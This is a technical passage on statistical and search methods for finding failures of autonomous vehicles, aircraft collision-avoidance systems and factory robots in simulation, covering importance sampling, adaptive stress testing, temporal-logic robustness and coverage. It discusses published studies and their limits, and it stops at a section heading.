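Simulation removes the danger and most of the cost of each mile, but plain random simulation needs just as many failures. The usual method, called Monte Carlo sampling, draws disturbances from the disturbance model and counts the share of runs that fail. If the failure probability is *P* and the tester does *N* runs, the typical relative error is

√((1 − *P*) / (*N* *P*))

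Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes 10⁶ / 0.1², or 100 million, runs, of which about 100 fail. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate on real roads to within 20% at 95% confidence takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. The numbers of failures are similar because a 95% margin is about twice the typical error, so a 20% margin corresponds to a relative error of about 10%.

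At one second of computing per run, 100 million runs take one processor about three years and a thousand processors about 28 hours, which is feasible for a company. But deaths on the road are much rarer than one in a million runs. A ten-second run at 25 mph covers about 0.07 miles, and over that distance a car as safe as human drivers has roughly a 1 in 1.3 billion chance of a death. Estimating that chance to within 10% takes about 130 billion runs, or four years on a thousand processors. The engineers would have changed the software long before the runs finished.

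### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets round this by simulating dangerous disturbances more often than they occur and then correcting for having done so. The tester draws each disturbance sequence *x* from a *proposal distribution* *q* instead of the disturbance model *p*, and gives each failure a weight equal to the ratio of the two:

P(fail) ≈ (1/*N*) Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)] × 1{*f*(*xᵢ*) ∉ ψ}

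If the proposal *q* makes a failure a thousand times as likely as the disturbance model *p* does, each occurrence is given a weight of one thousandth. The resulting estimate is correct on average, provided that *q* can produce every failure that *p* can.

Suppose that a run has one disturbance, which follows a standard normal distribution, and that the car fails when it exceeds 4.75. The true failure probability is 1.02 in a million. The tester instead samples from a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on 4.75, so that about half the runs fail. The weight of a failure at *x* is

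*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) = e^(11.28 − 4.75*x*)

A failure at 4.75 has a weight of 12.6 in a million, and one at 5 has a weight of 3.8 in a million. The average weight over all runs, counting each safe run as 0, estimates the failure probability. The relative error falls to 10% after about 540 runs, compared with about 98 million for plain simulation.

This works so well because the tester already knows where the failures are. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) notes that the perfect proposal would contain only failures, in proportion to their probability under *p*. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so one run would be enough. But nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the failure probability.

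A poor proposal can give a worse estimate than plain simulation. Suppose the car also fails when the disturbance is below −4.75. The true probability doubles, but a proposal centred on +4.75 almost never produces a disturbance that low. The tester would report half the true probability, and the runs would agree so closely that the estimate would look precise.

Long runs add another difficulty, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every time step. The crosswalk test has 180 disturbances in three seconds. If the failure depended on only one of them and the proposal shifted each of the other 179 by half a standard deviation, the weights would vary so much that the tester would need more than 10¹⁹ times as many runs as it would without those shifts.

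### Finding a good proposal

The cross-entropy method starts with ordinary disturbances and moves the proposal towards failure in stages. It needs a score for how dangerous each run was. O'Kelly and colleagues use the smallest time to collision, which is how long the car would have taken to hit something if nobody had changed speed or direction. The method repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, which at first is close to the disturbance model.
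2. Pick out the most dangerous runs, for instance the worst 10%.
3. Adjust the proposal so that runs like these become more likely, using the weights to favour those that are also likely under the disturbance model.
4. Stop when the dangerous runs are actual failures, and use the final proposal to estimate the failure probability.

In the one-disturbance example, the worst 10% of the first batch are above 1.28 and average about 1.76, which becomes the proposal's new centre. With large batches, the centre then moves to 3.32, 4.80 and finally 4.94. Four rounds are enough to find a region that plain simulation would reach about once in a million runs.

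Multilevel splitting uses a different idea. It breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of moderately unlikely ones. In the crosswalk test, the levels could be smaller and smaller gaps between the car and the pedestrian, ending in contact:

P(fail) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(fail | last level)

The tester runs a batch, keeps the runs that reach the first level, and replaces the rest with copies of them. To make the copies differ, the tester can continue each one from the moment it reached the level with new random disturbances, if the simulator can save its state. Otherwise, the tester makes small random changes to the disturbance sequence, rejects any that no longer reach the level, and accepts the others at a rate consistent with the disturbance model. The tester then repeats the process for the next level.

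With six levels, each reached by one in ten runs from the level before, the final probability is one in a million. In ideal conditions, about 32,000 runs give a 10% error. That is far more than the 540 in the earlier example, but splitting doesn't require the tester to choose a family of proposals in advance. It depends on a good danger score. If one kind of failure looks harmless until the last moment, splitting may discard its early stages and never find it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes methods based on such random changes as generally practical only when there are few disturbances, unless the tester has special knowledge of the system or can differentiate through it.

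### What the methods have achieved

O'Kelly and colleagues tested a complete driving system, including its neural networks, on a simulated stretch of the I-80 motorway. They trained models of the surrounding drivers on recorded traffic, then used the cross-entropy method to vary those models and the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. They also report a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real driving, but much of that comes from the simulator, which runs up to 30 times faster than real time on a single processor.

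A gain of 2 to 20 times is much smaller than the factor of about 180,000 in the one-disturbance example. A motorway has many disturbances, and nobody knew beforehand which combinations were dangerous. The gain also depends on how rare the event is, and in the experiments it grew as events became rarer, so speed-ups from different papers are not directly comparable.

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues reported testing a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster than in ordinary simulated traffic. They trained the vehicles around the test car with a method called dense reinforcement learning. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, explains that the method removes the long periods when other road users behave as expected and keeps the moments that demand action, such as a driver running a red light. This suits importance sampling because the simulated drivers need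 to depart from normal behaviour only at critical moments. At all other times the weights equal 1 and add no noise. The experiments included a real car on motorway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. A possible weakness is that a failure may begin in a moment that the method discards as uneventful, for example when the software loses track of a distant pedestrian.

Both approaches benefit from a score that shows how close a run came to failure, but some systems give only a pass or a fail. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* handles such systems by fitting a statistical model that predicts, for any input, whether the system will fail and how uncertain the prediction is. Each round adds three tests: one where the model is uncertain, one to refine the predicted boundary between safe and failing inputs, and one at a likely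 failure. The fitted model takes little compute to run, so the tester can evaluate it at 250,000 points and weight them by the disturbance model.

In 999 tests of a neural network that finds runways in camera images, the method found 571 failures, where plain simulation would have found about six. It estimated a failure probability of 0.58%, and the estimate settled after just over 400 tests. Plain simulation would need about 17,000 tests to estimate the probability with a 10% error. The detector's true failure probability is unknown, so the stable estimate could still be wrong. Artificial problems with known answers provide a better check. On two of them, the method's error was below 1% after 999 tests, while the same statistical model fitted to evenly spread or random tests had errors of 17% to 58%. On a third, an even grid did almost as well. All of these problems, including the runway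 detector, had only two inputs, and covering the space of possible inputs gets much harder as the number of inputs grows.

Delecki and colleagues studied longer runs with more disturbances. Their proposal is a neural network that shifts the disturbances at each time step according to the current state, so it can push a pedestrian differently depending on where the car is. The cross-entropy version they compared it with used the same proposal at every step. They gave each method 50,000 runs, repeated this ten times, and measured the average error against an estimate from 10 million plain runs.

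| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall left or right, and the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were on average 54% too low and varied little between trials, as in the example with two-sided failures. An engineer who saw only these estimates might have trusted them more than those from plain simulation, which varied widely.

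The state-dependent method did best on all four systems, but the smallest errors in the table are less certain than they look. Ten million plain runs of the pendulum produce only about 200 failures, so the reference value itself has a typical error of about 7%. On the crosswalk, the method reduced error only about threefold compared with plain simulation. It also gave useful information about the car, because the learned pedestrian slowed down in front of it and so stayed in its path for longer.

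### How far the disturbance model can be trusted

If the disturbance model is wrong, a faster method only reaches the wrong number sooner.

In the one-disturbance example, this error can be far larger than the tester's 10% margin of error, which doesn't account for it. If the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is 7.9 in a million, almost eight times the estimate. The shape of the distribution matters even more. If the disturbances follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the failure probability is 840 in a million, more than 800 times the estimate. Yet the two distributions look much alike in everyday data, since the t distribution puts 95.1% of disturbances within two standard deviations of the mean and the normal distribution puts 95.4% there.

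A tester can use recorded data to catch the largest mistakes in the assumed distribution of disturbances. Among 10,000 recorded disturbances, about eight would exceed 4.75 under the heavy-tailed distribution and almost certainly none under the normal one. Ruling out smaller mistakes takes much more data. By the same formula as for death-free miles, showing that fewer than 3 in a million disturbances exceed 4.75 takes about a million observations, none of them above 4.75. Importance sampling has reduced the number of simulator runs, but the tester still needs a lot of evidence about rare disturbances.

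Defenders of simulation can reply that disturbances are much easier to observe than deaths, since every filmed pedestrian provides data without anyone getting hurt. A rare failure may also require several moderately rare events to happen together. If it requires three events that each occur one time in a hundred, 10,000 observations are enough to estimate each event's probability to within about 10% of its value.

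This is the best argument for the approach, but multiplying the three probabilities to get one in a million assumes the events are independent. Heavy rain can blind a sensor, make the road slippery and lead a pedestrian to run with their head down. If each of the other two events has a one in ten chance once the first has happened, the combined probability is one in 10,000. A disturbance model therefore needs data on how disturbances occur together, but dangerous combinations are rare in any recording.

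O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the failure probability is meaningful only to the extent that testers can estimate how road conditions and other drivers behave. Their recordings show human drivers among other human drivers, so they contain no information about how people react to an automated car. *Bayesian Safety Validation* assumes that aircraft approach the runway at an angle with a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.5°, and says that real flight data would give a more realistic answer. Its developers are using the method to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft, so the quality of that assumption has practical consequences.

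Testers can at least measure how much the result depends on the disturbance model. Since each run's weight is *p*/*q*, they can replace *p* with other plausible models, recalculate the result from the same runs, and report the range. This works only if the original runs cover the disturbances that the new models make likely, and it can't account for kinds of events missing from the simulator.

Comparisons between software versions are usually more reliable than absolute failure probabilities, because an error in the disturbance model affects both versions. If an update cuts the estimated failure probability tenfold under every plausible model, it has probably made the car less prone to the failures the simulator can produce. But if one version fails mainly when pedestrians run and the other mainly when sensors are noisy, their ranking depends on how often people run and how noisy the sensors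 are.

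## Algorithms that search simulations for failures

Engineers need to know how a car fails as well as how often, because they can't tell from a failure rate alone what to fix. Search algorithms look for examples of failures by running a simulation, measuring how close the car came to failing, and using the result to choose what to simulate next.

The simplest version is falsification. In the notation of the crosswalk test, the task is to

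find *x* such that *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ

Any disturbance sequence *x* that violates the requirement ψ will do, so falsification needs no disturbance model. The search for the most likely failure does need one:

maximise *p*(*x*), subject to *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most likely failure because falsification, which looks for any failure, can stop at a crash that nobody could have avoided. A search for the most likely failure continues until it finds a more ordinary one, such as a crash in which a pedestrian speeds up slightly while the sensors misplace them by half a metre.

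The most likely single failure may not belong to the most common kind. Suppose a pedestrian can cause a failure by dashing into the road in one way, with a probability of 3 in a million, or by drifting slowly into it in a thousand slightly different ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million. A search for the most likely failure returns the dash, although drifting causes over 300 times as many failures.

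### Turning a requirement into a number

Like the cross-entropy method, these searches need to score each run by how close it comes to failure. Runs closer to failure get lower scores, and the search minimises the score. For collisions, the score is usually the miss distance, the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian during the run.

Miss distance is not enough for a requirement with several conditions. Testers can write these in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). Suppose that someone is standing in the crosswalk and that, for five seconds, the car must always be at least 2 m away from them or moving at no more than 0.5 m/s. With *d* for the distance and *v* for the speed, the requirement is

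ψ = □[0,5] ( *d* ≥ 2 or *v* ≤ 0.5 )

The *robustness* of a run is the margin by which it satisfies the formula, or violates it if the number is negative. A few rules are enough to calculate it:

- A comparison such as *d* ≥ 2 scores its margin, *d* − 2.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

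For this requirement, the robustness is

ρ = min over time of max(*d* − 2, 0.5 − *v*)

In the following run, the car starts 35 m away at 11.2 m/s and brakes at 2.8 m/s² after one second.

| Time (s) | *d* (m) | *v* (m/s) | *d* − 2 | 0.5 − *v* | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 11.2 | 33.0 | −10.7 | 33.0 |
| 1 | 23.8 | 11.2 | 21.8 | −10.7 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 | −7.9 | 12.0 |
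| 3 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | −5.1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | −2.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The run fails when it is checked ten times a second, with a robustness of about −0.4. At 4.6 seconds, the car is 1.6 m away and still moving at 1.1 m/s. The table skips that moment, and the lowest number in its last column is 0.5, so the run seems to pass from the table alone.

The robustness also depends on the units. With speeds in km/h, the same once-a-second check gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the robustness, and that it is hard to minimise because it does not change smoothly. Testers can rescale the variables, but only if they know the range of each one.

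A search for the most likely failure can use the same cost function until it finds a failure. It then switches to minimising −*p*(*x*), which favours a more probable crash rather than a worse one.

### Optimisers, trees and learned adversaries

Optimisation methods treat the whole disturbance sequence as a single list of numbers, with 180 in the crosswalk test. *Simulated annealing* makes a small random change to the list and runs the simulation again. It keeps any change that lowers the objective value, and keeps a change that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ). With β = 1, the search keeps a change that adds a metre to the miss distance 37% of the time, and with β = 5 less than 1% of the time. Starting with a low β and raising it lets the search escape local minima early on and converge later.

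A *genetic algorithm* keeps the sequences with the lowest costs from a batch and combines them, for instance by joining the first second of one pedestrian's movements to the last two seconds of another's. It then makes random changes and repeats the process.

*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the results so far, much as *Bayesian Safety Validation* does, but uses it to look for the lowest cost. It next runs a sequence for which the model predicts a low cost or is very uncertain. This suits slow simulators because the method puts a lot of computation into choosing each run, but it usually works poorly with hundreds of inputs.

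All these optimisers need only one number from each run. Their main weakness is that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the run's length.

Tree methods avoid some of this work by reusing the beginnings of runs. The best known is the *rapidly exploring random tree*:

1. Start the tree with the initial state of the scene.
2. Pick a random target state, such as one with the car 10 m from the crosswalk and the pedestrian in its lane.
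3. Find the state in the tree that is closest to the target.
4. Try some disturbances from there, and add the resulting state that gets closest.
5. Repeat until a branch reaches a failure.

Stanford AI Lab describes how this method found failures of an adaptive cruise control system. The failures involved complex movements by the car in front that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. The method needs a simulator that can return exactly to an earlier state and a sensible measure of how close two states are. That measure is hard to define when a state mixes positions, speeds and indicator lights.

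*Reinforcement learning* uses trial and error to learn a rule for choosing the next disturbance from the current state. It can handle long runs and simulators that are themselves random, but Corso and colleagues note that it may need many runs and that its training can be complicated and brittle.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. The learner plays the part of the environment and tries to make the system fail. It has three ingredients:

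- The **state** is the state of the simulation, such as everyone's position and speed. If the simulator hides this, the list of actions so far can stand in for it, because replaying them recreates the same state.
- The **action** is the disturbance at the next time step. If the learner can't set disturbances directly, it can choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator instead.
- The **reward** depends on whether the run has ended, and how.

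| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | *R*, a fixed bonus |
| The run ends without one | −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance |
| Any earlier step | log *p*(*x* \| *s*), the log-likelihood of the disturbance |

The learner maximises the total reward. Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total. The bonus for failure must be large enough that even an unlikely failure earns more than a likely safe run.

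Without the likelihood term, nothing would steer the learner toward crashes in which the pedestrian moves plausibly. Suppose the pedestrian's acceleration follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and that an extra 0.4 m/s of walking speed is enough to cause a crash. The pedestrian could accelerate at 4 m/s² for one time step of a tenth of a second, or at 1 m/s² for four steps. Compared with no acceleration, the first option lowers the log-likelihood by 4²/2 = 8 and the second lowers it by 4 × 1²/2 = 2. The second is therefore e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, so the learner selects it.

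*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* replaces the log-likelihood with −log(1 + *M*), where *M* is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a disturbance differs from the average. The paper calls this formula a proxy for probability, but it can rank a less likely failure above a more likely one. In the example, the jolt scores −1.6 and the push −2.8, so the learner would favor the jolt, even though it is 400 times less likely.

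### Near-collisions in the air

Adaptive stress testing began with ACAS X, the aircraft warning system that researchers tested using only random seeds. Lee and colleagues tested US Federal Aviation Administration prototypes that told pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft got too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically.

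They used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats these steps:

1. From the start of the encounter, follow seeds that earlier runs have tried. At each point, choose the seed with the highest *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). Here *Q* is the average total reward after using that seed, *n* is how often the search has used it, *N* is how often the search has reached that point, and *c* sets how much to explore.
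2. Occasionally try a new seed instead. With the settings in the study, a point that the search has visited 100 times has about 25 seeds.
3. On reaching a new point, complete the run with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the run if it is the best so far.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time. The starting positions were likely to lead to a near-collision, so these figures measure how well the search finds failures rather than how dangerous flying is.

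The most useful discovery involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, deciding which should climb and which should descend. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and the system told them to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, so the finding was not entirely new, but it is good evidence that the search can find real design flaws.

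Other results were less realistic. In some, the pilot steered the wrong way for the whole five-second reaction time before obeying the instruction. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues note that real pilots get an earlier traffic warning, which they did not simulate, so such manoeuvres are even rarer than the model predicts.

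They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which only one of them failed. Out of 27,000 saved runs for each comparison, 28 had a near-collision with ACAS X but not TCAS, and 39 had one with TCAS but not ACAS X. These counts are consistent with large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the risk by 17% to 54%, but those simulations are much better evidence of which system is safer. The paired search is useful because it shows engineers what got worse. For example, ACAS X alerts pilots later to avoid unnecessary alarms, and this sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

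### Driving software at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* applied the method to a crosswalk scenario. The learner controlled one or two pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors. It received a penalty of 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian at the end, so near misses were penalised less than wide ones.

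The driving software responded only to pedestrians who were already in the road, so the search produced collisions by moving people quickly off the kerb. Tree search and deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose disturbances, both found collisions in all three versions of the scene. Deep reinforcement learning found more likely collisions in fewer simulation steps. Tree search's collisions were less likely partly because it left small, unnecessary disturbances throughout the run.

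The developers already knew about the flaw and said their driving model was unsafe. The experiment therefore shows that the search can exploit a known weakness, but not that it can find one a careful engineer would miss.

Distance can also be a misleading guide to danger. A pedestrian about to run out from between parked vehicles may be further from a passing car than one waiting safely on the kerb. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) presents a version of adaptive stress testing for autonomous vehicles that doesn't use heuristics such as distance.

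### Four open driving systems

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested four openly available driving systems: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. They calculated where failures were likely instead of having an algorithm search freely for them.

They studied when a car switches from waiting to going. In the merging test, the car gives way at a junction while another vehicle approaches on the main road and a third is ahead. They used the car's own acceleration and braking to calculate the smallest gaps that would always allow a safe merge. They then tested gaps from 0 to 320 m, first in steps of 40 m and then in smaller steps wherever the car switched from waiting to going.

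Of 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27%) revealed a defect. Defects included accidents, software crashes, blocking the road, and breaking rules such as the one against stopping inside a junction.

| Task | Tests | With a defect | With an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 21.5% | 6.8% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 50.2% | 6.1% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 34.8% | 0% |

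The 27% should not be read as a crash rate, because the tests concentrate on difficult gaps, and a finer grid around those gaps could change the percentage without any change to the software. A low defect count can also be misleading. Autoware had no defects in the lane-change tests because it never changed lanes. Carla's system broke no rules at traffic lights, but at 10 m/s or more it always stopped, even when it could have crossed safely.

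Apollo could pass a hard merging test and still fail an easier one with more free space ahead. It had only eight accidents in 1,002 merging tests, all when it started from a standstill with the approaching vehicle 90 m away. In that situation, Apollo merged safely when the vehicle ahead was 5 to 30 m past the junction, waited when it was 35 to 85 m past, and pulled out and hit the approaching vehicle when it was 90 m or more past.

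Li and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may be better than these open ones. Their simulator gave the driving software the true positions of other vehicles, so the tests could not reveal a perception failure like the one in Tempe. The system in Carla assumed average braking of up to 15.6 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can deliver, so some of its successes are doubtful.

### Starting from near misses

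Most simulated drives end without incident, but some contain a moment when a small change would have caused a crash. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, built a tool called Foresee to find these moments. It works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary simulated drive that ends without a crash.
2. Record every vehicle and pedestrian that came close to the car, and rank the encounters by how nearly the paths crossed.
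3. Cut out a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of the riskiest encounters.
4. Make small changes to the clip, such as swapping the other vehicle for a faster model or altering its steering, and run it again.

They tested two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, in the Carla simulator, with 34,416 simulations in the main comparison. They compared Foresee with a version that chose clips at random and with SelfOracle, which looks for camera images unlike those in its training data. The table shows the average number of collisions each method found with 10-second clips and up to four clips per drive.

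| Driving system | Random clips | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| Transfuser | 21 | 23 | 28 |

Together, these results give the paper's main figure of 129% more collisions than random choice. Nearly all of the gain came from InterFuser, and the statistical effect on Transfuser was very small.

For InterFuser, Naziri and Stocco also tried a clip around every second of every drive. This took about 43 days of computing and produced 233 collisions. Foresee found 40% as many with far less computing. The exhaustive search is a valuable check because most studies cannot estimate how many failures they missed.

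Foresee has no disturbance model, so engineers can't use it to estimate how likely the collisions it finds are. It also picks the other vehicle's steering angle at random from the simulator's full range, and some of the resulting swerves may have been impossible to avoid. The comparison counts all collisions, regardless of which vehicle caused them.

Foresee can only vary what is already in the scene. Language and video models can generate scenes that nobody has put on a list of parameters, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a child chasing a dog between parked cars. However, these scenes may be physically impossible, and they come without a probability. The models are best used as a source of ideas, which testers then turn into simulations with adjustable speeds and distances and search for failures in the usual way.

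### Simulated workers

In a factory, the disturbance is often a worker doing the steps of a job in the wrong order. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) searches in simulation for mistakes of this kind that would injure a worker.

In their example, a worker fetches a part from a storage station, waits for a mobile robot to pass, and puts the part down in front of a robot arm. The arm starts when a floor mat senses the worker's arrival. The worker has four possible actions: walk to the other station, pick up, put down and wait. Six steps allow 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences, but only 266 are possible because, for instance, the worker can't put down a part before picking it up. Each sequence can also vary in how fast the worker walks and where on the table they put the part.

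The search measures how far a sequence is from the correct one by counting errors. An error can be an extra action, a missing action, a wrong action or two neighbouring actions in the wrong order. It then scores the danger at each moment:

- If the robot is moving slowly, typically below 250 mm/s, the risk is 0.
- If it is faster but not touching the worker, the risk is e^(−distance), with the distance in metres. At half a metre, this is 0.61.
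- If it hits the worker at such a speed, the risk is 1 plus the force of the impact divided by the permitted force for that part of the body.

Huck and colleagues counted a behaviour as hazardous if the risk exceeded 1.7, which means an impact above 70% of the permitted force. The search first ran sequences with normal movements, starting with those closest to the correct one. It then adjusted the walking speed and the position of the part in the riskiest sequences to make them riskier still.

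With 500 simulations, this search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random choice. With 300, it found 16.9, compared with 17.2 for random choice. It probably had no advantage with 300 because it spent 60% of its budget on the first stage, so it could try only 180 of the 266 sequences and had 120 runs left for making them worse. With 500, it could try all 266 and had 234 runs left. Even with 300 simulations, the hazards it found were closer to normal work, with an average of 2.6 errors compared with 3.0 for random choice, so they may be more likely to happen.

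The researchers planted the safety flaws themselves, and the simulated worker could not take an unexpected path across the floor. That omission is important because the die-cast operator in Michigan died after getting past a rail, and the man in Goseong died after a colleague pressed the reset button while he was still inside. To find accidents like these, a tester would have to add actions such as "climb over the rail" and "press reset". Adding two actions would raise the number of six-step sequences to 46,656. The filter that removes impossible sequences would also have to keep those that are possible but forbidden, because workers sometimes break rules.

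Robots that learn their behaviour need a different kind of search. Huck and colleagues assume that the robot always reacts the same way to the same worker, which is reasonable for a programmed arm. A learned policy may react differently if the light changes or the worker wears gloves, and some policies choose their movements partly at random. The search has to vary what the robot sees and repeat each promising case, because one safe run does not show that the next will be safe. This favours reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation, which can handle random results, over tree methods that rely on exact replay.

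### Absurd crashes and the question of blame

A common complaint is that these searches produce crashes nobody could have prevented. Engineers who have to review hundreds of cases in which pedestrians deliberately step in front of the car will soon stop reading them. The likelihood term helps only to the extent that the disturbance model is accurate. Testers can also penalise other road users for breaking traffic laws. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds further terms to the reward in a crosswalk test.

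Li and colleagues offer a stronger reply by starting every test from a position in which a safe action exists, so any crash is avoidable in principle. Running two systems on the same scenarios gives similar assurance, because a near-collision that occurs with ACAS X but not with TCAS was avoidable.

Simple rules about fault work less well. Li and colleagues' software assigns fault to whichever vehicle hits the other with its front. This rule would put the approaching vehicle at fault in 593 of the 781 merging accidents (76%), because it ran into the car under test. But the approaching vehicle had priority, and the car under test had pulled out in front of it. Li and colleagues sensibly count these accidents as defects anyway.

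A more informative question is whether the car could still have stopped when it could first have known about the danger. In the crosswalk test, a car that starts braking after one second needs to decelerate at only 2.6 m/s² to stop in time, so if the pedestrian first shows signs of crossing at that point, a collision is the car's failure. If the first sign comes after more than two and a half seconds, braking alone can't prevent a collision, though a slower approach might have.

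Another option is to compare the car with a model of a competent human driver. Li and colleagues caution that showing a car is better than humans overall may hide cases where it crashes and a human would not. In one such case, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured woman.

Legal fault is a poor basis for deciding which test results to discard. Elaine Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the woman in San Francisco had entered one against the signal. A tester who discarded every run in which the pedestrian broke a rule would have discarded simulations of both crashes.

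### One failure or many

A search that has found an effective way to cause a crash tends to keep repeating it, so engineers may fix that weakness and miss the others. To find other weaknesses, they can restart the search from different positions, as Lee and colleagues did with their 100 encounters, or reward it for finding failures unlike the earlier ones.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, try instead to learn the whole range of failures. They work backwards from collisions to estimate *v*(*s*), the probability that the car will eventually crash from each state *s*. They then choose each disturbance with probability

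*p*(*x* | *s*) × *v*(*s*′) / *v*(*s*)

where *s*′ is the state that the disturbance leads to. Suppose another driver keeps a steady speed with probability 0.99, after which the chance of a crash is 0.001, or speeds up with probability 0.01, after which it is 0.2. The overall chance of a crash is 0.00299, and the method makes the driver speed up in 67% of runs instead of 1%. If the estimates are exact, this is the perfect proposal distribution for importance sampling, and every run ends in a crash.

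The number of states grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, which makes the full problem hard to solve. With 900 possible states per vehicle, two vehicles have 810,000 combinations and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. The method therefore solves the problem for the test car and one other vehicle at a time, and trains a neural network to combine the solutions. It found more failures than random simulation and the other comparison methods in scenes with two and five vehicles. Because it splits the scene into pairs, it could miss a crash that depends on three vehicles at once, as in the ACAS X coordination problem, unless the neural network learns it from runs of the full scene.

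### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of their two-aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether those encounters were safe or the search had failed. Random runs without a failure put an upper limit on the failure probability, as miles driven without a death do for a fleet's death rate. A guided search gives no such limit, because its runs are not random draws from the disturbance model.

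Coverage measures give a partial answer by describing how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possibilities. Corso and colleagues' survey describes several:

- **Dispersion** is the size of the largest untested gap. If pedestrians can walk at 0 to 2 m/s and the tests use 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s, no speed is more than 0.5 m/s from a test.
- **Star discrepancy** measures unevenness. If eight out of ten tests use the slower half of the speeds, that half has 80% of the tests but only 50% of the space, a difference of 0.3. The star discrepancy is the largest such difference for any region.
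- **Growth** is how much coverage increases with each new test. When it falls close to zero, more tests of the same kind add little.

These measures work well with a few inputs. The crosswalk test has 180, so trying just a high and a low value of each would take about 10⁵⁴ runs. Testers can instead measure coverage of the states that the scene reaches, such as combinations of position and speed. But some states are impossible to reach, so nobody knows what full coverage would be, and coverage may stop growing because the search is stuck rather than because it has reached every possible state.

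Tests with high coverage can also miss a narrow failure. Apollo's merging accidents all occurred with the approaching vehicle at 90 m, and none occurred at 85 m or 95 m. A grid with a test every 40 m would have looked complete but missed all of them.

Testers can check a search algorithm by planting faults in a copy of the software and counting how many it finds. If it finds 19 out of 20, then finding none in the real version is stronger evidence that the software is sound than if it had found only five. The planted faults need to resemble real ones, but people tend to plant the kinds they have already thought of, so past accidents are a better source. A search should be able to rediscover both the loss of tracking history in Tempe and the restart in San Francisco before testers rely on it to approve a new car.

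## Physical tests, and whether simulation matches them

A failure found in simulation matters only if the real car or robot would fail too. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways a simulator can mislead its users. If its conditions are easier than real ones, it creates false confidence, because it misses failures that would happen on the road. If it has faults of its own, it creates false alarms, and engineers spend time on problems the real system doesn't have. Physical tests can expose both errors, but they are slow, and testers can't put people in danger to run them.

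### Staged conflicts on a closed track

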